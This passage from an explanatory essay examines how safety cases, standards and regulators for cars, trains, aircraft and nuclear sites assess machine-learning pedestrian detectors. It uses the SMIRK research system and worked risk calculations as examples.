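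On the internal test data, the same check had removed 431 false positives and lost only 20 correct detections, or 0.02 percent of them, compared with 1.8 percent on the verification data. Both sets came from the same simulator, with the same road and light, and differed mainly in which people crossed the road. This is a reason for caution about premise 4, because a real road differs from the simulator much more than the two sets differ from each other.

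Once SMIRK's novelty check has rejected an object, the system treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter, so a wrong rejection in one frame can prevent braking altogether. In the safety case, this is acceptable because the driver remains in control. But a driver who has not reacted to the pedestrian is a weak backup, so premise 5 has little support for these misses.

In the last row of the table, the test limit is looser than the written requirement. The requirement is that 99 percent of five-frame sequences have no more than one miss, so at most 1 percent may have two or more, but the test allowed 3 percent. With its novelty check, the component had two or more misses in 2.3 percent of sequences, which passes the test but fails the requirement as written. The independent verification still concluded that the component met every requirement.

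### What would have to change for a real road

Borg and colleagues acknowledge many of the ways their simulator differs from a real road. Almost nothing in the scenes varies except the pedestrian and some moving clouds, and every object is scripted. The detector was therefore trained on very few things other than pedestrians. Adding images of cylinders was essential for training it to distinguish people from simple shapes. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all the shapes share a simpler one, so the system tests might have had different results with realistic radar. The novelty check was so unreliable at close range that they switched it off for objects less than 10 m away. They also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

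They expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car and the data and deployment stages to change most. For the example car, some requirements would also have to change. SMIRK does not have to recognise anyone sitting or lying in the road, and its domain excludes night scenes and scenes with a second pedestrian or a parked car. Its rule that a rejected object stays rejected assumes a single object in view. In a street, the software would first have to keep track of which object it had rejected. Otherwise, it might reject a child running after a plastic bag because it had already rejected the bag.

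The manufacturer would also need images from a moving camera, with blur, vibration and dirt. It would need thousands of encounters with different people, and many ordinary objects that the detector should ignore. Borg and colleagues found in earlier work that very similar scenarios can produce considerably different results in different simulators, so the manufacturer could not simply replace road tests with more simulation.

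In a real car, the novelty check would have to cover both the whole image and the area around the detected object. When Borg and colleagues gave it the whole image, it showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog but could not separate simple shapes from pedestrians. They therefore limited it to the area around the detected object, which gives it little chance of detecting that the car has left its operating domain. Premise 6 depends on detecting such changes.

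### Uncertainty in the argument itself

A safety case can contain accurate measurements and still leave a reader unsure whether its argument is complete and valid. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call this lack of knowledge assurance uncertainty and trace it to three sources: the environment, which nobody can model completely; the observations, which come from imperfect sensors; and the technical system, whose models may be wrong.

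They also grade uncertainty by how far numbers can express it, using a scale from the economist Sheila Dow. At the first two levels, outcomes vary by chance, but engineers can calculate probabilities and confidence intervals. With more than 90,000 images within 50 m, the interval around SMIRK's measured miss rate of 0.18 percent is very narrow if the images are independent. The third level concerns whether the evidence is relevant and complete. The miss rate is much weaker evidence here because all the images show the same three people. At the fourth level, people do not know enough about how the system and its surroundings work to assign reliable probabilities. For example, nobody knows which features of a real street would cause SMIRK's detector to fail.

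More images of the same three people would narrow the interval but would not reduce the doubt at the third and fourth levels. Burton and Herd therefore recommend combining measurements with qualitative arguments and continuing to revise both after the system enters service.

They adopt an earlier proposal to keep the safety argument separate from the reasons for trusting it. To give those reasons, engineers justify three kinds of assertion: that the stated context is right, that the evidence is sound, and that the conclusion follows. For each assertion, they state their grounds, the remaining doubts and why those doubts are tolerable. For SMIRK, a reviewer would ask whether the domain description is correct, whether the testers counted misses correctly, and whether a component that passes these tests is safe enough. The 3 percent limit would fall under the third question, because a correct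 count of misses does not show that the component meets a stricter requirement.

### Recording what could defeat the argument

In Assurance 2.0, a method Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in 2020, engineers search for such doubts as they build the case. They write each doubt into the argument as a defeater and investigate it. They can then refute it with evidence, change the system or the claim to remove it, or accept it as a residual doubt and explain why it is small enough. They aim for an argument that no credible new information would overturn.

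For SMIRK, one defeater might be that the novelty check rejects people whose clothes were not in the training data. The verification results support this defeater. The developers could then retrain the check with more varied clothing, allow a rejected object to be accepted again, or exclude construction workers from the operating domain. Excluding construction workers would make the argument valid but the product much less useful, since they often stand in the road.

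Bloomfield and Rushby also ask how strongly a piece of evidence separates a true claim from a false one. A system that fails to brake in one encounter in 100 would still have a 78 percent chance of braking in all 25 of 25 independent test scenarios. SMIRK's 25 successful detections are therefore almost as likely for a system that misses one pedestrian in 100 as for one that misses one in a million. The detections show that the parts of the system work together, but they provide very little evidence about how rarely it fails.

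This method still depends on somebody thinking of the defeater. A long list of refuted doubts can look impressive even if the important one is missing. The method works best when people who did not build the system write the list, and when they use incident reports from similar systems to find doubts that nobody on the project would have raised.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for evidence to support it, whereas people doing hazard analysis should look for ways in which it is unsafe. The best-known example is Britain's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that people had widely assumed the aircraft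 was safe anyway, which undermined its safety case.

SMIRK's safety case has milder signs of the same problem. The looser limit for five-frame sequences remained in the published paper. The independent testers belonged to the same project as the developers, and the whole team reported their results. Three members of that team, all from organisations that had developed the model, decided that two of the final system tests had passed.

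Defenders of safety cases reply that bias affects any assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics something to examine. SMIRK also supports this reply. Because Borg and colleagues published their requirements and raw counts, an outsider can find the looser limit and the rejected construction worker. A manufacturer that keeps its safety case confidential does not get this outside scrutiny. It can pay a separate team to argue that the system is unsafe, but that team needs access to the raw results and a reason to search thoroughly. Somebody other than the project manager also has to decide whether the team's objections have been answered.

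### Circular evidence for representative data

Premise 2 can be criticized as circular. Engineers describe the operating domain, collect data that fit the description, and then cite the fit as evidence that the data represent the domain. If the description omits umbrellas, the data will probably lack them too, and comparing the two will not reveal the omission.

SMIRK is an extreme case because its data match the operating domain by construction. Borg and colleagues took the domain's pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue, then generated the data from the same catalogue. This is legitimate for a system that will only run in that simulator, but the same procedure would not show that the data match a real road.

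Evidence that does not come from the description can break the circle. Borg and colleagues used such evidence to a limited extent when they compared the ages and sexes of the human figures in their data with Swedish statistics. Children make up 12.5 percent of their data, while children and young adults together make up 12 percent of pedestrian deaths. Salay and colleagues suggest using weather records and vehicle sales to estimate how often particular conditions and colours occur. Such statistics can correct the proportions of known conditions but do not identify unknown ones.

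To look for unknown conditions, the manufacturer can record ordinary encounters at random and ask people to note anything relevant that the description omits. If they examine 3,000 independent encounters and find no omissions, the manufacturer can claim with 95 percent confidence that such observers would notice an omission in at most one encounter in 1,000. This argument is no longer circular, because the observers could have found the description incomplete. The claim still depends on where and when the cars recorded, and people may miss a difference that matters to the detector, such as a slight change in the camera's colours.

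### Whether confidence can be computed

Suppose assessors are 95 percent confident in each of the six premises. If their doubts are independent, their confidence that all six are true is 0.95⁶, or 74 percent. If the doubts never coincide, it is 70 percent, and if the same fact would defeat all six premises, it is 95 percent. Their confidence that all six are true therefore also depends on how the doubts are related, which they usually don't know.

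More elaborate methods use Bayesian networks or theories of evidence to combine the parts. Burton and Herd point out that these methods need reliable confidence values for the individual elements, so the result still depends on subjective judgement. A formula also cannot account for a premise that the assessors left out. For example, Cheng and colleagues' proof for enlarged boxes at first lacked the premise that labels cover the pedestrians, and this omission would not have lowered a confidence score.

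One reply is to replace the single score with a worst-case limit. Confidence in the conclusion is at least 100 percent minus the sum of the doubts about the premises, however those doubts are related. For 95 percent confidence, assessors can therefore allow a total doubt of at most 5 percentage points, or less than 1 point per premise. Salay and colleagues estimate three bounds with 99 percent confidence each, so all three hold together with at least 97 percent confidence, provided that the test frames are independent and representative. They acknowledge that the rest of their argument still needs a more systematic treatment of confidence.

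The worst-case limit quickly becomes uninformative. If the manufacturer of the example car is 80 percent confident that its data represent the streets where the car will drive, confidence in the argument cannot exceed 80 percent, however strong the other five premises are, and modest doubts about those premises could lower it to 60 percent. Engineers can use this result even if they don't trust the exact figure, because it shows that another million images from the same streets would help less than a few thousand from new streets.

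## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

The manufacturer of the example car also has to satisfy safety assessors and regulators, who have no definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels either. Standards and regulations instead use something easier to examine, such as a test dummy, a set of scenarios, requirements on the data or the manufacturer's own argument. The manufacturer usually still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

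A standard test dummy is the simplest substitute for a complete specification of what a pedestrian looks like. NHTSA's rule on automatic emergency braking specifies the pedestrian dummies and the track tests in which a car must avoid hitting them. Anyone can check the result without knowing how the detector works. But a detector that recognises every dummy may still miss a man carrying a mattress, and a few dozen runs without a collision are weak evidence about rare misses.

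### Known and unknown scenarios

Engineers who follow ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without a technical fault, judge scenarios and not single images. A scenario is hazardous if the system's behaviour in it could lead to harm, and known if somebody has identified it. This gives four areas:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | An adult crosses a dry street at noon, and the car brakes in time | The detector finds people in dark coats on unlit streets too late |
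| Unknown | Nobody has tested a woman carrying a ladder, but the detector would find her | Nobody has thought of the man with the mattress, and the detector misses him |

Engineers reduce the known hazardous area by improving the system or restricting its operating domain. They look for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving in varied conditions, simulating unusual combinations and analysing the weaknesses of the sensors and the model. Once they find such a scenario, they can treat it like any other known hazard. They must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though they do not have to find every hazardous scenario.

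*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers turn an acceptable risk into validation targets, measurable goals for each class of scenario. Suppose the example car may miss one pedestrian in a million encounters, and a quarter of encounters happen at night. If the manufacturer allots half of the permitted misses to the night, the limit there is two per million encounters, and showing that the car meets it takes 1.5 million night encounters without a miss. The daytime limit is 0.67 per million, which takes 4.5 million daytime encounters without a miss. The total of 6 million is twice what a single overall claim would need, but the separate limits prevent good daytime results from hiding poor detection at night.

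ISO 21448 also applies to some hazards that receive no safety level under ISO 26262, where engineers rate severity, exposure and how well the driver can control the situation. Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm describe a hands-off steering feature that switches on outside its operating domain. They assigned this hazard no safety level because the driver remains responsible. People could still be severely injured, so ISO 21448 requires the developers to assess the residual risk. The driver of the example car is also responsible, so a manufacturer that looked only at the ISO 26262 rating might examine its detector less rigorously than it should.

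### Requirements for the learned component

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for the AI component itself. Developers derive its safety requirements from a definition of the input space, from desired properties such as robustness, and from known insufficiencies of the technology. For the example car, the input space might include town streets at night in heavy rain. The robustness requirement might be that drops on the lens raise the miss rate by no more than a tenth. SMIRK's poor recall at the edge of the frame is a known insufficiency, so the developers could set a separate miss-rate limit for people just entering the field of view.

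This is close to Salay and Czarnecki's advice to write the strongest possible partial specification. Developers still have to choose the "tenth" and decide whether their description of the input space is detailed enough. The standard cannot supply conditions they have overlooked.

UL 4600, an American standard for products that operate without human supervision, requires a safety case. It covers the whole vehicle and its life in service, and does not prescribe a particular design or test. ONR found that it repeats much of the content of older standards, but thought its lists of pitfalls could help reviewers find defeaters. In the same study, ONR was much more critical of ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated vehicles that excludes sensors based on machine learning and requires only about five tests.

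In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) checked nine standards, technical reports and laws against five limitations of neural networks: poor generalisation, high demand for computing power, lack of explainability, implausible outputs (such as a pedestrian in mid-air) and lack of robustness. In their assessment, UL 4600 addresses all five and ISO 26262 addresses none. ISO 21448 addresses generalisation, plausibility and robustness but not computing demand. They consider ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive guidance on risks specific to machine learning, but conclude that the documents together do not fully cover the limitations.

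Their comparison shows whether a document addresses a limitation, not whether following it produces a safe detector. It also doesn't cover the lack of a complete specification. Pavlitska and colleagues mention ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that lists "specificability" among the properties of camera perception, but they chose a different list because it was tied more directly to how networks behave. A document could therefore address all five limitations without helping a developer decide what the detector's correct output is.

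### Trains

A driverless train has a narrower task than a driverless car. It must detect people and dangerous objects in the space it will pass through, and people close enough to be pulled in by its suction, while avoiding unjustified emergency braking. Thomas and Conrad (2025) report in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that the railway software standard EN 50716 mentions AI but gives no guidance on using or certifying it.

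The usual checks on software fail for neural networks. Testers of ordinary programs measure how much of the code their tests have run, because code the tests never run may contain unintended functions. A neural network runs almost all of its code on any image, so one randomly chosen image can achieve high coverage. Reviewers also cannot trace a parameter to the requirement it fulfils.

Thomas and Conrad recommend restoring some of this traceability by dividing the operating domain into many "micro" domains, each with its own requirement, training images and tests. One could cover a person standing beside a straight track at dusk in light rain. An assessor could then check whether every micro domain has enough data and good enough results. But there are far too many combinations of conditions to treat each separately, so developers have to use broader categories. Thomas and Conrad expect such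 measures to give a learned component only a low level of safety integrity. For most safety-critical uses, other components have to compensate for its errors.

European railways can justify a risk by following an accepted code of practice, comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or estimating the risk explicitly. No code of practice exists for safety-critical machine learning. Driverless metros are a poor comparison because they run in a protected environment. Explicit estimates for automated driving functions have produced targets from safety integrity level (SIL) 1 to, in exceptional cases, SIL 3. SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 3 allows at most one in 10 million hours. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a 1 percent probability of failure on demand appropriate.

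Developers could support a claim of a 1 percent failure rate with 299 independent and representative encounters without a miss. The effect of that rate on safety depends on how often the train needs the system. If a person is on the track once in 10,000 hours, a 1 percent failure rate produces one miss in a million hours. The example car meets 20 relevant pedestrians an hour, so the same rate would produce a miss every five hours, although its driver would deal with almost all of these misses.

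### Aircraft and nuclear sites

Aviation has the strictest targets, usually limiting failures that could destroy an airliner to one in a billion flight hours. Some of its visual tasks are also easier to specify than pedestrian detection. A landing system detects a runway of known size at a surveyed location, so engineers can calculate where it should appear in the image.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, issued guidance in 2024 for learned systems that assist people or work with them. Its central idea is learning assurance, in which developers describe the operating domain, derive data requirements from it and justify their claim that the model generalises. In November 2025 EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for AI.

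A joint industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has taken longer than planned. According to Thomas and Conrad, publication was due at the end of 2024. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a committee presentation, shows that by August 2025 the committee was aiming for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, a list of the committee's documents, gives June 2027 as the target for supporting information. Manufacturers planning a product now therefore have to allow for further changes in what certifiers expect.

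Thomas and Conrad also mention that, as an alternative to following detailed standards, a developer can argue that a system has three overarching properties. "Intent" means that the defined behaviour is what people want, "correctness" that the system behaves as defined, and "innocuity" that anything beyond the definition does no unacceptable harm. Intent is hard to show for a learned detector, even before anyone tests correctness, because its developers cannot fully define the behaviour they want.

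British nuclear assessors judge safety software on two "legs". The first, production excellence, covers the quality of development, from the specification to a test programme that checks every function. The second is a set of independent measures to build confidence, including a thorough examination of the finished system by people outside the development team. The ONR study accepts that a complete specification is not practical for the complex tasks given to machine learning, but does not settle how an independent team could check a specification embedded in training data.

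It also found that the existing guidance did not make clear what each leg has to prove. The guidance could mean that each leg separately shows the software is fit for purpose, or that the second leg only examines weak points in the first. This matters for a detector because two teams that use the same images can repeat the same omission. In 2024 the British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators published joint, non-binding considerations for AI.

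| Sector | Typical operating domain | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Example car | Town streets by day and night | The manufacturer derives its own target |
| Driverless train | The space around one track, in the open | SIL 1 to SIL 3, or 1 percent on demand |
| Airliner | Known runways and controlled airspace | One in a billion flight hours for catastrophic failures |
| Nuclear site | Defined tasks on a licensed site | Depends on the safety function, as low as reasonably practicable |

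These rates cannot simply be ranked because they apply to different things. The airliner's limit applies to the failure of an aircraft function after all its backups have failed, whereas the 1 percent for trains applies each time the train needs its perception system.

### The National Academies on the gap

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2025 advisory report from the US National Academies, contrasts an image classifier that is 97.0 percent accurate with a common safety requirement of one error in a billion. It concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close this gap alone, so engineers have to add other sensors, fault detection, or components that detect when their own outputs are uncertain.

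The conclusion is sound, but the two numbers are not directly comparable. The accuracy figure is for a model published in 2019, and an answer counts as correct if the right class is among the model's five best guesses. The committee also gives no unit for the one-in-a-billion figure. It would allow one error every 9,300 hours if it applies to each frame from the example car's camera, but one every 114,000 years if it applies to each hour.

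The committee states that training examples are the specification of a learned component, and that this specification "will always be incomplete". Salay and Czarnecki reject the idea that a training set can serve as the specification, but both sources recommend specifying how much data developers need and how the data must vary. The National Academies also recommend that the people who test the system write their own data requirements and collect their own data. If several teams working separately arrive at similar requirements, that is evidence that the requirements are valid. Having separate teams write requirements would be a practical way to strengthen the second leg of the nuclear approach, though teams with the same training may still share blind spots.

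The committee also describes a paradox in testing novelty detectors. Developers who collect examples of novel inputs will usually want to train on them, which makes the inputs no longer novel. They can hold some back to measure how many the detector catches, but the result applies to future novel inputs only if the known ones are representative. Nobody can check that before the system enters service, so no manufacturer can prove it to a regulator before approval. The committee therefore wants manufacturers to keep collecting novel cases while the system is in use and retraining it on them.

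In one of its findings, the committee calls for learned components that keep a verified level of accuracy throughout their operating domain. For a pedestrian detector on public roads, this is a research goal that manufacturers cannot promise to meet today. The committee also says that learned perception will never be perfect and that the rest of the system must allow for its errors.

### International and European law

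On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum voted for a regulation on automated driving systems, which do all the driving while they are active. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) reports that manufacturers must submit a safety case, run a safety management system, monitor their vehicles in service and show that their simulations are credible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation is number 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheelers.

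A notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the parties to the treaty six months to object to the regulation. Unless more than one fifth of them do, it takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News (2026) expected it to enter into force within about a month, which is sooner than the treaty procedure allows. The United States is not a party to the treaty, but GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists a parallel text, GTR No. 26, for countries outside it.

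The regulation requires a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but does not set a procedure for showing this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposed change to the UN guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they define such a driver and apply the comparison. They could combine several approaches, and none would count as better than the others. Two manufacturers could therefore define the driver differently, and the approval authority would have to judge whether both definitions are reasonable. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party was still reviewing the guidance in September 2026.

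The European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, also combine performance requirements and tests with documentation. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios throughout its life.

The EU AI Act applies indirectly to perception systems in cars. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that needs independent assessment under certain EU product laws. For some of these products, the Act's requirements on data, robustness, documentation and human oversight apply directly. For cars, trains and aircraft, the European Commission instead has to take the requirements into account when it writes new rules under the existing vehicle, rail or aviation law. A carmaker therefore has to watch for changes in type-approval law, the rules under which authorities approve new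 vehicle models.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The August 2028 date does not by itself make the Act's detailed requirements apply to cars.

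The example car falls outside the UN regulation on automated driving because its driver remains responsible. American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The National Academies note that the road safety regulator, NHTSA, usually becomes involved near the end of development, whereas the aviation regulator takes part early. The Academies want manufacturers of safety-critical learned systems to show that a system is safe enough before broad use, so that regulators do not depend on investigating accidents.

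### When the remaining risk is acceptable

People who agree on a detector's miss rate can still disagree on whether it is low enough. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that developers can use to decide this under ISO 21448. A positive risk balance means the system prevents more harm than it causes. GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good", compares a new system with the one it replaces. ALARP requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable. In British practice, that means adding a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. MEM, or minimum endogenous mortality, limits the additional risk of death to a small fraction of the lowest natural death rate of any age group. Railway practice puts this limit at one death per 100,000 people a year.

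Suppose a manufacturer sells a million cars with a camera-only braking system. In one year, drivers of these cars fail to brake in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians in which a careful driver would normally have stopped in time. The system misses one pedestrian in 100, so 100 are hit, and its false detections cause 40 rear-end collisions, one of them fatal. The manufacturer's previous system missed one in 200 and caused as many rear-end collisions. A careful driver would have hit 20 of the 10,000 pedestrians. Adding a radar that costs €50 per car and lasts 15 years would prevent 90 of the 100 pedestrian collisions without causing more false braking.

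| Test | Comparison | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | 9,900 collisions prevented, 40 caused | Acceptable |
| GAMAB | 100 pedestrian collisions, 50 with the previous system | Not acceptable |
| Careful driver | 100 pedestrian collisions, 20 with a careful driver | Not acceptable |
| ALARP | The radar costs about €37,000 per collision prevented | Not acceptable without the radar |
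| MEM | About one additional death per million people a year | Acceptable |

With the radar, the system leaves only ten pedestrian collisions and passes every test. If no such radar existed, the current system might satisfy ALARP, but it would still do worse than a careful driver. It is debatable whether that should count against the system, because the drivers in these 10,000 encounters had already failed to brake. The comparison is more natural for a driverless car, where the system takes the driver's place.

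The careful-driver test can also be too lenient. At 50 km/h, the example car needs 19 m to stop, but a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 37 m. A system that ignored everyone who first appeared between 19 and 37 m ahead would have no more collisions in those encounters than a careful driver. Under ALARP, the manufacturer would have to justify ignoring those people. The UN regulation also requires the absence of unreasonable risk, which gives an authority separate grounds to object.

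Thomas and Conrad describe the same difficulty with train drivers. Simply assuming one human error in 1,000 hours leads to demanding targets for perception. But recent studies suggest that drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles even in good visibility, because they often have little chance to see the obstacle and react in time. A target based on that performance would permit a far worse system.

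A positive risk balance does not depend on who is hurt. If 50 of the 10,000 encounters involve wheelchair users, all 50 could be among the 100 people the camera misses, and the balance would still be strongly positive. The manufacturer would discover this only if it set a separate target for wheelchair users.

The choice of test also determines how much evidence the manufacturer needs. To show that the detector's miss rate is no higher than the careful driver's, one pedestrian in 500, the manufacturer needs about 1,500 encounters without a miss. A positive balance would allow a much higher miss rate, but to show one, the manufacturer also has to know how much harm false braking causes. Forty rear-end collisions a year among a million cars is one per 25,000 car-years. That rate is too low to measure before the cars are on sale, so the manufacturer has to estimate it from how often the system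 brakes falsely and how closely other drivers follow.
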